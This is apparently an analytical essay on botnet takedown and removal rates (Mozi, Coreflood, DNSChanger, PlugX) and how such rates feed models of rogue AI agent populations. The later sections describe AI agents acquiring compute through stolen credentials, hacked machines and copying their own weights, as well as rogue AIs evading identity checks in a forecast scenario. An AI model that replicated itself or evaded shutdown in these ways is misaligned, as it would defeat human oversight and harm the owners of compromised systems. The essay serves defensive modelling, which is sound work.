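Suppose β is 10 a day and the removal rate h is 0.5 a day. The botnet then holds 95% of the devices it could infect. If defenders double h to 1 a day, it still holds 90%. But if they permanently patch half of the vulnerable devices, K falls by half, and so does β, because a random scan is half as likely to find a target. The botnet then shrinks to 45% of the original pool. Patching therefore reduces a fast-spreading botnet much more than cleanup that leaves devices vulnerable.

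A botnet can grow quickly when it becomes able to infect more devices, as Hajime did in March 2018. On 24 March, its operator released an update with an exploit for MikroTik routers. In the last hour of that day, Herwig and colleagues counted an average of 42,674 active bots. An hour later the average was 71,026, and by the start of 26 March it had reached 93,467. In Russia, the count rose from about 500 bots to nearly 6,000 within ten hours of the release.

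In May the operator added an exploit for another type of router, ten days after the router's flaws became public. The number of bots peaked at 95,746 within 31 hours. Growth stopped quickly both times, which suggests that Hajime had found most of the newly vulnerable devices it could reach. It didn't keep them all, and by the end of May the average number of bots was back to about 42,000.

Mozi has had no recent updates. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of the malware and five sets of instructions in circulation, and no new versions or instructions appeared during their measurements. The newest flaw that the bots exploited dates from 2022. Mirai needed its operators to keep reinfecting devices, but Mozi seems to persist without operators, perhaps because its infections can survive restarts.

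### Did Mozi recover from the kill switch?

Mohammed and colleagues say their figure of 12,501 hosts a day is in line with the averages from earlier studies, which were about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. Taken literally, that comparison would mean the kill switch made no lasting difference.

The 2022 figure, however, is the sum of each network's peak number of simultaneously active bots, not a daily count. The daily count for 2022 was 20,672 addresses, so the 2025 count is about 40% lower. Some of that gap may come from the number of crawlers. The 2022 team used three, and its count rose visibly when it added the third. Mohammed and colleagues used one, though they also had the reactive telescope. The two studies show that Mozi's size was of the same order of magnitude in both years, but not whether it had fully recovered.

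They also do not show what happened in between. The best record of the fall comes from the honeypots of the security company ESET. The number of addresses these honeypots recorded dropped by 89% within a few days in August 2023, according to ESET's *Threat Report H2 2023* (2023).

The collapse in Mozi's activity was almost certainly real, not a fault in the honeypots. WeLiveSecurity's *Who killed Mozi*, ESET's own account, dates the fall to 8 August in India and 16 August in China, and such a fault would be unlikely to affect one country a week before the other. ESET also recovered the kill switch, which was signed with the botnet's private keys, so ESET suspected that it came from either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate.

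If the kill switch had cut Mozi's 2022 level of 20,672 addresses by 89%, about 2,300 would have been left, and the botnet would have had to grow more than fivefold to reach its 2025 level. Without any regrowth, about 60% of the bots would have had to survive. That is hard to reconcile with ESET's figure unless its honeypots were very unrepresentative.

ESET's counts of new Mozi bots may not reflect changes in the botnet's size. ESET counted almost 500,000 new bots in the first four months of 2022, 383,000 in the next four and 289,000 in the last four, and concluded that Mozi was gradually losing its ability to spread. But crawlers measured a nearly constant population from July 2022 onwards, with an average change of 1.3 bots a day. The results may differ because ESET counted only addresses it had never logged before, which would become scarcer over time even if the botnet stayed the same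 size.

The botnet most likely shrank sharply and then regrew somewhat. But ESET measured the fall, and Mohammed and colleagues used different instruments to measure the later level, so the difference between their figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Any regrowth probably relied largely on devices that the kill switch had not reached, because the switch turned off remote login services and blocked some of the ports that attackers use. In Nelson's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, the ESET researcher Bešina explains that these defences stayed in place after a restart. The equation predicts that a botnet will bounce back within days if its cleaned devices remain vulnerable, so these defences would also explain why Mozi didn't.

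### What refills the pool?

In 2021 the Chinese security group Netlab expected the Mozi botnet to shrink slightly each week while still infecting new devices, according to Paganini's *Mozi botnet still alive*. One would expect a slow decline if owners gradually patched or discarded old equipment and nobody updated the malware. The total can stay level only if other vulnerable devices replace the ones that leave.

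Some devices become available to infect when somebody plugs them in, even if they are old. A second-hand router, for example, can have a ten-year-old flaw. Other devices have been online for years but out of reach behind shared addresses. They become exposed if the provider gives each customer a separate address, or if one device behind the shared address is infected with Mozi and attacks its neighbours. A device can also become available again when a rival botnet loses control of it.

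In 2022 and early 2023, such changes caused large swings in individual networks while Mozi's total stayed steady. The number of bots in one network varied between 1,534 and 7,817. In another, the number jumped several times. The first jump coincided with the appearance of a block of addresses that the crawlers had not recorded before, which suggests the provider had made a group of vulnerable devices reachable.

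The clearest recent example is Pakistan, where infections began to rise around 3 September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues traced most of the increase to one provider, Cyber Internet Services, where the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014. Afterwards, most attacks from the affected networks used an exploit for an old Netgear router. The team hypothesizes that people had connected old or unsupported devices, which Mozi then infected.

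The concentration in one provider fits that explanation, but the exploit is weak evidence for it, because it shows which flaw the bots were attacking and they may have been infected with Mozi through a different one.

A change in the provider's addressing could have produced the same rise by making existing bots visible. Mohammed and colleagues rule this out because the number of identifiers per address in Pakistan remained stable, but their chart of that ratio ends in mid-July, about seven weeks before the rise. If the provider had moved customers from shared to separate addresses in September, the ratio would have fallen as the number of addresses rose. A crawl that continued into the autumn could have detected that drop.

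## How much faster do infections fall when defenders remove them remotely or set a deadline?

Owners clean their devices one at a time, and many never learn that their devices are infected. Defenders who control the server that bots contact can reach much of a botnet within days. Mozi's kill switch also reached much of its botnet within days.

Operations against Coreflood in 2011 and DNSChanger in 2011 and 2012 produced enough counts of infected machines to calculate half-lives. The totals from a later campaign against PlugX show how many machines authorities treated, not how many remained infected, so they give only a rough idea of the effect.

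### Coreflood and the stop command

In April 2011, the US Department of Justice and the FBI seized five command-and-control servers and 29 domain names used by Coreflood, Windows malware that was about ten years old. A court order let them reply to infected computers in the United States with a command that temporarily stopped the malware, according to iTnews' *FBI hijacks Coreflood botnet*.

The command did not uninstall Coreflood. Each time the computer restarted, the malware started again, contacted the government's substitute server and received another stop command. Suppose Magpie worked the same way, with each computer restarting once a day and waiting a minute for the command. Magpie would then run for only one minute a day, which would protect the owners well. But all 10,000 computers would still be infected, and if the server went offline, Magpie would run all day again. In the balance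 equation, a stop command by itself changes neither N nor h.

The number of requests fell quickly anyway. On 13 April, the day after the seizure, the substitute server received nearly 800,000 of these requests, or beacons, from American computers, and a week later it received fewer than 100,000 (the figures come from an FBI affidavit that CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* describes). A fall from 800,000 to 100,000 is three halvings, so the half-life of the total was

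7 days / 3 = 2.3 days,

and the net decay rate was 0.30 a day. Conficker's total took 77 weeks to halve in the median country.

One infected computer could send several beacons a day, because a Coreflood bot connected every time it restarted, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. This makes the botnet's size uncertain but doesn't affect the measured rate of decline, provided that people kept restarting their computers equally often. They may not have, because eWeek dates the lower count to 22 April 2011, which was Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off. That date would also lengthen the half-life to three days.

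### What made the beacons stop?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size of International Botnet* gives two reasons for the fall in Coreflood infections. The malware could no longer update itself to avoid antivirus software, and victims notified by the FBI and internet providers removed it from thousands of computers. One hospital network had about 2,000 infected machines.

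Cleaning thousands of computers can't explain a drop of 700,000 beacons a day unless each one restarted dozens of times a day. Either antivirus updates must have caused most of the drop, or the bots began to contact the server less often for some other reason. For example, if running bots also sent beacons between restarts, the stop command would have reduced the count without cleaning any computers.

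Computers outside the United States offer a rough comparison because the court order did not cover them. Their beacons still fell by about 75%, according to The Hacker News' *FBI vs Coreflood botnet* (2011), which is two halvings, compared with three in the United States. If the comparison is fair, the stop commands and other measures used only on American machines account for one of the three halvings.

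The Hacker News suggests that infections fell abroad because of a parallel effort to contact foreign internet providers. Notices alone probably didn't persuade the owners of three-quarters of the computers to clean them so quickly. Antivirus updates are a more plausible cause, since the seizure probably also stopped many foreign bots from updating themselves. Providers may also have blocked the bots' traffic, which would have hidden the infections without ending them.

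The American decline later reached 95%. FBI agent Kenneth Keller credited the bureau's notices, according to eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs*, although the Justice Department had earlier credited antivirus updates too. The FBI eventually sent some computers a command to uninstall Coreflood, but only after their owners had consented in writing. This requirement helps explain why the remaining infections were hard to remove. Keller thought only a blanket uninstall would stop all the beacons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*, but the FBI did not ask the court for one.

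### DNSChanger and its deadlines

DNSChanger changed one setting on the computers it infected, the address of the DNS server they used to look up website names. It switched them to servers run by criminals, who sometimes returned false answers to redirect people's web traffic and profit from advertising.

Police arrested the gang in November 2011, but switching off its servers would have left the victims unable to open most websites. A court therefore allowed the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit, to run legitimate DNS servers at the gang's old addresses until March 2012. ISC's founder, Paul Vixie, who installed the replacements, estimates in CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012) that there were about half a million victims. Hundreds of thousands still depended on the replacements as the March deadline approached, and the court extended it to 9 July.

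The replacement servers were also good for counting infected computers. An infected computer contacted them whenever somebody used it to browse the web, so they would rarely miss a machine in daily use. But DNSChanger could also change the settings of home routers, and those homes stayed in the servers' log even if no computer there was still infected.

Shared addresses caused an error in the other direction. On 22 May 2012 the DNSChanger Working Group, which coordinated the cleanup, was tracking 333,908 addresses, while Google estimated that more than 500,000 systems were infected. Krebs on Security (2012) gives both figures, and Brian Krebs explains in a comment below the article that Google counted browser cookies, which are closer to a count of devices. Comparing Google's estimate with Vixie's figure of half a million from six months earlier would suggest that the botnet hadn't shrunk.

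The working group's figures show a decline. The table lists Vixie's estimate, followed by counts reported by CIO Insight's *FBI Prepares to Shut Down DNSChanger Temporary Servers, Infections Remain* (2012), Krebs on Security, F-Secure and Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012).

| Period | Count at start | Count at end | Half-life of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2011 to 2 February 2012 | about 500,000 | about 450,000 | 19 months |
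| 2 February to 22 May | about 450,000 | 333,908 | 8 months |
| 22 May to 11 June | 333,908 | just over 300,000 | 4 months |
| 11 June to 8 July | just over 300,000 | about 211,000 | under 2 months |

The first half-life is very uncertain. If the botnet had 550,000 computers at the start instead of 500,000, the half-life would be ten months. The later rows are more reliable. Since the gang was in custody and new infections were probably rare, the rates of decline in those rows should be close to the removal rate h.

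Cleanup was slow at first, partly because the replacement servers worked so well that owners saw no sign of a problem. Fixing it was also a nuisance. Vixie writes that many would have to reinstall Windows and that most people couldn't check or repair a router's settings. Google (2012) reports that many notices didn't reach the right people or came in the wrong language, and found that only half of those affected spoke English as their main language. In a presentation that May, Merike Kaeo of ISC called the results "lukewarm at best" (Kaeo (2012), *Cyber Crime Remediation*).

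### Did the July deadline speed up cleanup?

The total fell faster as 9 July approached. At the February-to-May rate, about 294,000 addresses would have remained on 8 July, 83,000 more than actually did.

Google probably contributed to the fall in DNSChanger infections. On 22 May it announced that it would warn affected users directly on its site. Researchers at Georgia Tech later compared how providers had handled DNSChanger, using a provider that did nothing as the baseline. M3AAWG (2013), an industry group that works against malware and spam, reports that phone calls, notices on bills and redirection to special web pages were among the most effective methods. Warnings shown directly to infected users also worked better than general posts and news articles. Providers were not randomly assigned their methods, so those that made phone calls may have differed from the others in other ways.

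Some of the extra decline may have come from providers redirecting traffic rather than from cleanup. By March, many providers were starting to run substitute DNS servers so that their customers would not lose service in July. When a provider redirected its customers' requests to such a server, those customers disappeared from ISC's log, but their computers stayed infected. A second presentation, *DNS Changer* (Kaeo, 2012), warned that this redirection could make the websites that tested for infection give infected users a clean result. We can't tell from the counts how many of the 83,000 addresses disappeared for this reason, but providers had the most reason to redirect requests just before the deadline, when the total was falling fastest.

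Large organisations had responded much more strongly to the original March deadline. On 2 February, the security company IID (2012) reported that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had at least one infected computer or router. By 23 February it found only 94 infected companies, which gives a half-life of about 15 days, counted from the publication of the first figures. Among 55 major government entities, the number infected fell from 27 to three.

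The decline then slowed sharply, to a half-life of more than six months between February and late June. On 5 March the judge extended the deadline by four months, and in late June 12% of the Fortune 500, about 60 companies, were still infected. The infected share of government agencies had been steady for almost three months, according to iTnews' *Fortune 500 firms still infected with DNSChanger*.

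This is the best evidence that the deadline mattered, but there are other explanations. IID's first report may have alarmed companies as much as the deadline did. Companies with good technical staff would also have finished first, leaving slower or less interested ones, so progress would have slowed even without an extension. IID's count of 94 was a minimum, so the first fall may have been smaller than it looks.

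### What happened when the service ended?

ISC switched off the replacement servers on 9 July. Anyone still infected lost service unless their provider had stepped in, as many had. Verizon believed that up to 10,000 of its customers still had DNSChanger, and it directed them to a page that offered instructions and 30 days of free technical support, according to Route Fifty.

Switching off the servers also ended the infection count, so this record has no measured rate for the effect of the cut-off. F-Secure's *DNSChanger Wrap Up* (Sean, 2012) reported on the day of the cut-off that infections were still decreasing, but its figures came from the weekend before. The computers that lost service remained infected. Kaeo had warned that the malware could still download other harmful programs, and Vixie feared that other criminals would set up their own DNS servers and recapture many of the victims.

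Some people thought the court should have let the service fail much earlier. Frank Bulk, in a comment on Vixie's article, proposed giving providers a week or two to warn customers and then turning the servers off. He also described suspending the internet connections of customers who ignored voicemails about a different technical problem, because nothing else got their attention. Vixie opposed permanent substitute servers but thought providers could use temporary ones to break their customers' connections in small batches, so that those customers would call for help.

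The closest thing to a test of this idea is the Mirai quarantine experiment, in which Çetin and colleagues found that 92% of customers in a walled garden were clean after 14 days. DNSChanger's victims would probably have taken longer, because reinstalling Windows is much harder than unplugging a camera.

### Deleting PlugX through a sinkhole

If defenders delete the malware remotely, they don't have to keep repeating a stop command or rely on owners to meet a deadline. Sekoia's sinkhole could do this with PlugX's built-in deletion command.

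Aimé and Meslay also wrote a more thorough remedy that could remove PlugX from an infected flash drive and restore the owner's files to their usual place. It needed six replies from the server instead of one, and it worked only on drives that were plugged in. They considered it very intrusive because it changed the contents of people's drives. The campaign mostly used the simple deletion command, which left flash drives infected.

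In ten countries, the sinkhole sent 59,475 disinfection payloads to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or almost 11 per address. Some addresses probably belonged to offices with many infected computers. Others may have belonged to a single computer that was repeatedly disinfected and then reinfected with PlugX by the same flash drive. Each of those disinfections would count as a removal in the balance equation, but reinfection would keep the total number of infected computers from falling.

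The FBI ran its own campaign to delete PlugX under nine warrants. The first was issued in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice says the campaign removed the malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

The American and international totals add up to about 9,800 if they do not overlap, roughly a tenth of the 90,000 to 100,000 addresses that contacted the sinkhole each day before the campaign. The comparison mixes addresses with computers, but it suggests that most of the botnet never received the command. At 2,000 new infections a day, a tenth of Sekoia's doubtful estimate, PlugX could have replaced all 9,800 in five days.

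Legal limits explain much of the small total. Sekoia let each country decide whether to disinfect its computers. Thirty-four countries asked for lists of infected networks and 22 were interested in disinfection, but only ten went ahead. Even if the command worked very well on the computers that received it, the worldwide removal rate could still have been low because so few received it.

### Why a sudden fall has no stable half-life

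Suppose defenders send an uninstall command to the 10,000 computers infected with Magpie. Within a day, the command removes Magpie from 8,000 of them. Firewalls block the command from reaching the other 2,000, whose owners continue to clean them at the old rate of 0.01 a day. There are no new infections. The last column of the table shows the half-life a researcher would calculate from the starting total and a single later count.

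| Days since the command | Computers still infected | Calculated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 10 hours |
| 7 | 1,865 | 2.9 days |
| 30 | 1,482 | 11 days |
| 90 | 813 | 25 days |
| 365 | 52 | 48 days |

Every calculation is correct, but the calculated half-life depends on how long the researcher waited. After the first day, the remaining infections always take 69 days to halve. A researcher who used the one-week figure to make a forecast would expect Magpie to disappear within about six weeks, but more than 1,300 computers would still be infected then.

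The share of infections that the command removed and the removal rate for the rest describe this decline better than a single half-life. Coreflood's American beacons fell by about 88% in a week, so the command removed about that share of American infections if beacons are a fair measure of them. Estimating the removal rate for the rest would require a series of dated counts after that week.

DNSChanger's rate of decline rose over time, so its line on a logarithmic chart gets steeper instead of flatter. If people clean their computers because a deadline is near, the removal rate depends on the number of days left, and moving the deadline also moves the period of fastest decline. A constant rate doesn't fit this kind of decline either.

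A sudden fall also needs averaging before anyone compares it with a continuous removal rate. If an operation removes a share p of a botnet once every T years, its average contribution to the removal rate is

−ln(1 − p) / T.

Coreflood had been active for about ten years. Averaged over that time, with p at 7/8, the operation adds ln 8 / 10, or 0.21 a year, to the rate of decline, a half-life of 3.3 years. The rate measured during the week of the operation, 0.30 a day, is about 500 times as high. The average is more suitable for a forecast over many years, but it doesn't show that the operators went a decade without such an operation.

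Whether the fall lasts depends on what the operation changed. An uninstall command reduces N once, but it does not repair the weakness that let the malware in or change the future rates of infection and removal. If the 2,000 surviving Magpie computers kept scanning and initially grew by 0.1 a day, they would pass 10,000 again in 16 days at that rate, or somewhat later as uninfected targets became scarcer. Mozi's kill switch also made devices harder to reinfect. The Coreflood and DNSChanger operations reduced the risk by seizing the operators' servers, and in DNSChanger's case by arresting the operators too.

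### Which operations leave a record?

The measured rates of decline come from botnets that defenders were able to take over, and cannot be assumed for others. Coreflood accepted the FBI's commands because it did not check who sent them. Many newer botnets do check, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). PlugX had a similar weakness, since it did not use public-key cryptography, which would have let it reject unauthorized commands. DNSChanger's servers were in the United States, where a court could order their replacement.

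The measurements also start late in the takedown. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) says a typical takedown takes months or years and includes identifying the infected machines, analysing the malware, patching the machines and seizing the control domains. A half-life measured from the day of the seizure leaves out most of this time, during which the botnet may still be growing.

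The people who run an operation usually publish its results, and they have reasons to present it as a success. For example, the Justice Department submitted its Coreflood figures to support a request to continue the operation. The figures could still be accurate, and an FBI agent stated the main ones in an affidavit. Defenders are also less likely to publish figures for a failed operation, so an average of published declines would probably be too high.

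News reports can exaggerate a decline further by starting from a number that measures something else. Shetty (2012), in *DNSChanger-affected PCs down to 300k from 4 million*, describes a fall of 92%. The four million probably counted all the computers infected over several years, including some that were clean long before the arrests. The fall from Vixie's half million was 39%. The later number was also out of date. The article, published on 7 July, gave 303,867 as the current total, but the FBI's figure for the next day was 211,000.

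Counts of infected computers often stop when the operation against the botnet ends. The FBI asked to shut down the Coreflood server because it was using "considerable law enforcement resources", even though some bots were still contacting it. A court set the date when ISC had to shut down its DNS servers. In both cases, the servers that kept the infections under control also counted them, so the counts end when owners are left to deal with the remaining infections themselves.

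## What removal figures do models of rogue AI populations need?

A rough removal rate taken from botnets is good enough for a model of rogue AI agents if the population is far from the threshold between growing and dying out. The rate has to be more accurate near the threshold, where a small error can change the forecast from extinction to rapid growth.

### The threshold in early virus models

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White were among the first to model computer viruses as epidemics. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, restate their equation. For a network of K machines, it is the balance equation with new infections slowing down as the network fills up:

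dN/dt = βN(1 − N/K) − hN.

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others in an otherwise clean network. It equals the average number of connections per machine multiplied by the daily infection rate along each connection. The removal rate h is constant and the same for every infected machine, and cleaned machines can be reinfected.

Suppose each PC exchanges floppy disks with ten others, and an infected PC infects each of them at a rate of 0.01 a day, or 0.1 a day in total. If owners remove infections at a rate of 0.09 a day, the virus levels off at 10% of all PCs. If they remove them at 0.11 a day, which is faster than the virus can spread, it dies out. A researcher whose estimate of the removal rate could be wrong by 20% wouldn't know which to expect. But if the removal rate were only 0.01 a day, the virus would level off at 90% of PCs, and a removal rate 20% higher would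 reduce that only to 88%.

Many real viruses seem to have had a birth rate below their death rate. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives this as part of the reason why only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared in real incidents. In a simulation by White and colleagues, a virus whose birth rate was 10% below its death rate caused only a very small outbreak among 100 machines.

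The equation works best when all machines have a similar number of connections. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for networks of any shape. In their model, a virus dies out if the removal rate is higher than the infection rate per connection multiplied by the network's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from the table of which machines are connected. If every machine has ten connections, this number is ten, and the two thresholds are equal.

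The average number of connections and the largest eigenvalue can differ a lot when a few machines have most of the connections. Suppose 100 PCs exchange disks only with one shared PC in a computer lab. The average number of connections is about two, so Kephart and White's formula gives a required removal rate of about twice the infection rate per connection. The largest eigenvalue of this network is ten, so the removal rate has to be about five times as high as the formula gives.

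### When removal responds to the outbreak

People don't remove viruses at a constant rate. In early 1992, publicity about one virus briefly raised the removal rate for many others. White and colleagues describe how news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March. People rushed to buy antivirus software, and reports of infections of all kinds rose sharply in the two weeks before that date. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

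Code Red, a worm that infected Windows web servers, provoked a much faster response. It began to spread widely at about 10:00 Greenwich time on 19 July 2001 and was programmed to stop spreading at midnight. It infected about 350,000 servers that day, but more than 150,000 of them had stopped spreading it before midnight because people had patched or restarted them or blocked their traffic.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, built a model that included this response. They also assumed that the worm slowed its own spread by overloading internet routers. If S is the number of servers that are still clean and vulnerable, their equation for the number of infected servers becomes

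dN/dt = [β(1 − N/K)³ · S/K − h]N.

The cubed term represents the congestion, and S/K is the share of servers that the worm can still infect. Infected servers leave the population at a constant rate h, as in the older model, but they never become vulnerable again. This assumption isn't quite right, because a restarted server could catch Code Red again.

Administrators patch clean servers slowly at first and faster as more servers have been infected. Each clean server has a chance of 0.06 · J/K of becoming immune per unit of time, where J is the number of servers that have ever been infected and K is the total number of servers. Once half of all servers have been infected, for example, this rate is 0.03.

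With β at 0.8 and h at 0.05, the number of infected servers peaks at time 29 and then falls, much as the observed number did. The simpler model that other researchers had used implied that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server by 19:00. Zou and colleagues estimated that it had infected about 60% of them.

In a separate simulation, the rate of removal depended more directly on the rate of new infections. For every two servers infected, one server chosen at random became immune, whether it was infected or still clean.

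The removal rate hardly mattered at the start of the outbreak, because β was 16 times as large as h. Doubling h would have cut the worm's initial growth rate only from 0.75 to 0.70. Zou and colleagues also didn't have to know h in advance, because they chose the parameters to match the Code Red data. They acknowledged that forecasting a future worm would require a way to determine the parameters beforehand. Someone modelling rogue AI agents has no such outbreak to fit, and the population may be much closer to the threshold.

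### What counts as an agent, and as a loss?

The model by Crawley and Tanaka counts active AI systems, which it calls units. A unit has an AI model, memory, tools and computing power, and can help add more units. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Copying an AI model's files to a new computer does not increase the population until an additional system is running there.

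The agents can add a unit by using stolen credentials to pay for a commercial model, installing a freely available model on a hacked computer, or copying their own model out of the company that runs it. They can also recruit an AI system that is already running.

A unit is lost when it runs out of computing budget, loses its access, or is detected and shut down. If police seize a server running ten agents, the population loses ten units, or none if the agents had moved to another server the day before.

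The model divides time into intervals of length τ, the average time an attempt to add units takes. During each interval the population loses a fraction μ of its units. In the simplest version, every agent makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ units on average when it does. The population then follows

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

This is the balance equation again, with a removal rate h of μ/τ. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

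Suppose there are 1,000 agents, each makes one attempt per interval, each success adds one agent, and 20% of the agents are lost in each interval. If 10% of attempts succeed, the population gains 100 agents and loses 200. The population grows only if more than 20% of attempts succeed. Starting with 10,000 agents wouldn't change this threshold, because gains and losses would both be ten times as large.

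### How collaboration creates a critical size

In the collaborative version, all N agents work on one shared attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the size of the group, and a success adds κN units. This would make sense if, for example, the agents found a way into a large computing provider and each of them could then use it to start new agents. The equation becomes

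τ · dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

A large group can now grow even if a small group of the same agents would shrink. The critical population size is the number of agents at which p(N) equals μ/κ.

To find it, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for p(N). They treat hacking as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each additional step of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far, but it also multiplies the number of paths to explore. If there are ten options at every step, a group needs about ten times as many agents to search one step deeper. Adding agents therefore brings slowly diminishing returns:

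1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and g is the collaboration gain (β in the paper). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size,

N_crit = N₀ · [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. With μ/κ at 0.20, the group has to double its success rate to keep up with its losses. The formula gives

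N_crit = 16 · (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) = about 463.

The laboratory would see its group of 16 agents shrink and might conclude that the model was safe, but a group of 500 would be expected to grow.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a "toy theory" and say it does not establish whether current populations are near such a threshold. They also point out a large gap in the evidence, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

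### How precisely must the loss fraction be known?

The exponent in the formula, 1/g, is almost 29 in this example, so a small change in μ/κ has a very large effect on the critical size. The table shows the effect of changing only the removal side of the example. Its outer columns use the lowest and highest collaboration gains that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add units, so these columns show only a plausible range.

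| μ/κ | Critical size, g = 0.025 | Critical size, g = 0.035 | Critical size, g = 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 157 | 82 | 37 |
| 0.20 | about 1,800 | 463 | 88 |
| 0.25 | about 23,500 | about 2,900 | 225 |
| 0.30 | about 371,000 | about 21,000 | 611 |

In the middle column, increasing the ratio from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the critical size about 250-fold. A group of 10,000 agents would be well above the critical size at a ratio of 0.25 and well below it at 0.30.

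For the paper's example, a 10% error in μ changes the critical size to about 230 or 950. Estimating the critical size to within a factor of two therefore requires knowing μ to within about 10%, even if every other number is exactly right. If μ could be half or twice the assumed value, the critical size could be anywhere from 16 to 1.7 million. Removal rates from the first Mirai quarantine experiment differed by a factor of 2.6 depending on which result was used.

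With a higher collaboration gain, errors in the removal rate affect the critical size less. At a gain of 0.069, the same doubling of the ratio from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the critical size about 17-fold. But a higher gain also lowers the critical size, so smaller groups could grow in the cases where a rough removal rate would be good enough.

### A removal rate is only part of the ratio

A model needs to include how long an attempt takes as well as the daily removal rate, because μ is the fraction of agents lost during one attempt. Suppose defenders remove 2% of agents a day and each success adds one unit per agent. If an attempt takes seven and a half days, μ is 0.15 and the critical size is 82. At ten days, μ is about 0.20 and the critical size is 463. At 15 days, the critical size is about 21,000. At the same daily removal rate, a population whose agents work faster therefore needs fewer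 members to grow.

Halving κ, the number of units added per success, has the same effect on the ratio as doubling μ. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow, whatever its size, because even an unbroken run of successes would at most replace the losses.

The ratio is also not enough on its own, because the equation describes the average outcome. In the collaborative version, each attempt either succeeds for everyone or fails for everyone. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.20. After a success the population is 1.8 times as large, and after a failure it is 0.8 times as large. At the critical success rate of 20%, these outcomes average out to no change. But a typical run has four failures for every success, and

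1.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.74,

so after five attempts the population has usually shrunk by about a quarter. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large.

A typical population in this example grows only if the success rate exceeds about 27.5%, which requires about 7,800 agents instead of 463. If κ is 0.1 and μ is 0.02, the ratio is still 0.20, but each success or failure changes the population much less, so a typical population grows once it has about 615 agents. Estimating the chance of takeoff, and not only the average number of agents, therefore requires separate values for μ and κ.

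### Does removal keep up as the population grows?

Crawley and Tanaka assume that each agent's chance of being lost, μ, does not depend on the number of agents, N. They suggest letting μ change with N as a natural extension, since a larger population may be easier to detect.

Even a modest rise in the removal rate as the population grows could prevent takeoff. With the paper's numbers, a tenfold increase from 463 to 4,630 agents raises the success rate only from 20% to 26%. If each success adds one unit per agent and the larger group loses 27% of its members per interval instead of 20%, it shrinks. But if defenders can shut down only a fixed number of agents a week, the fraction they remove falls as the population grows, and takeoff becomes easier.

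Removal also matters more if large groups have trouble working together. Crawley and Tanaka tried a version in which a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, limits how much useful work the group can do. With the limit they chose, the critical size rises only from 463 to about 550. But the success rate can never exceed about 23%, so raising μ/κ to 0.25 rules out growth at any size. Without the limit, the same increase only raises the critical size to 2,900.

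In another version, coordination becomes so difficult that large groups do less useful work than medium-sized ones. The population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. The highest possible success rate is about 20.5%, so a ratio of 0.21 would be enough to prevent growth. Under these assumptions, a slightly higher removal rate could change the outcome from takeoff to certain decline.

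Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to run gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measure how their success rate changes. They consider it equally important to find out how quickly unauthorised agents are shut down. That will be harder to measure in a laboratory, because it depends on how computing providers, police and the owners of hacked machines would respond.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

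A scenario doesn't need a removal rate if it gives the size of the population directly. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagines a wave of rogue AIs that begins in mid-2026, after somebody openly releases a capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out to copy itself and earn money. The number of rogue AIs grows exponentially to about 100,000 in November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

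Governments in the scenario, with help from AI companies, set up teams to find and shut down rogue AIs. They can't remove every rogue AI without closing most data centres, which would be too expensive. Instead, they begin to monitor computing power and later require cloud providers to check their customers' identities. Many rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, using stolen identities or paying people to help them.

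Ånestrand describes these efforts in words. The population figures, like a botnet's totals, give only a net rate. For example, if 100 rogue AIs were running on 1 July 2026 and 100,000 on 1 November, the population would have grown at a net rate of 0.056 a day, doubling about every 12 days.

Removal in the scenario is also very uneven. Defenders concentrate on rogue AIs with destructive goals, but there are only 3,000 of these in November, so shutting them all down at once would reduce the population by just 3%. About 70% of the rogue AIs are trying to earn money, partly for the people who deployed them, and those that stay within the law would attract much less attention. A single average removal rate would therefore be too low for the most dangerous agents and too high for most others.

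In a scenario where a stronger model leaks in early 2027 and quickly replaces most existing rogue AIs, each replacement ends one agent and starts another, much as rival operators took over the same cameras in the Mirai outbreak. A modeller who counted these replacements as removals by defenders would greatly overestimate the defenders' success.

### The forecast and the public record

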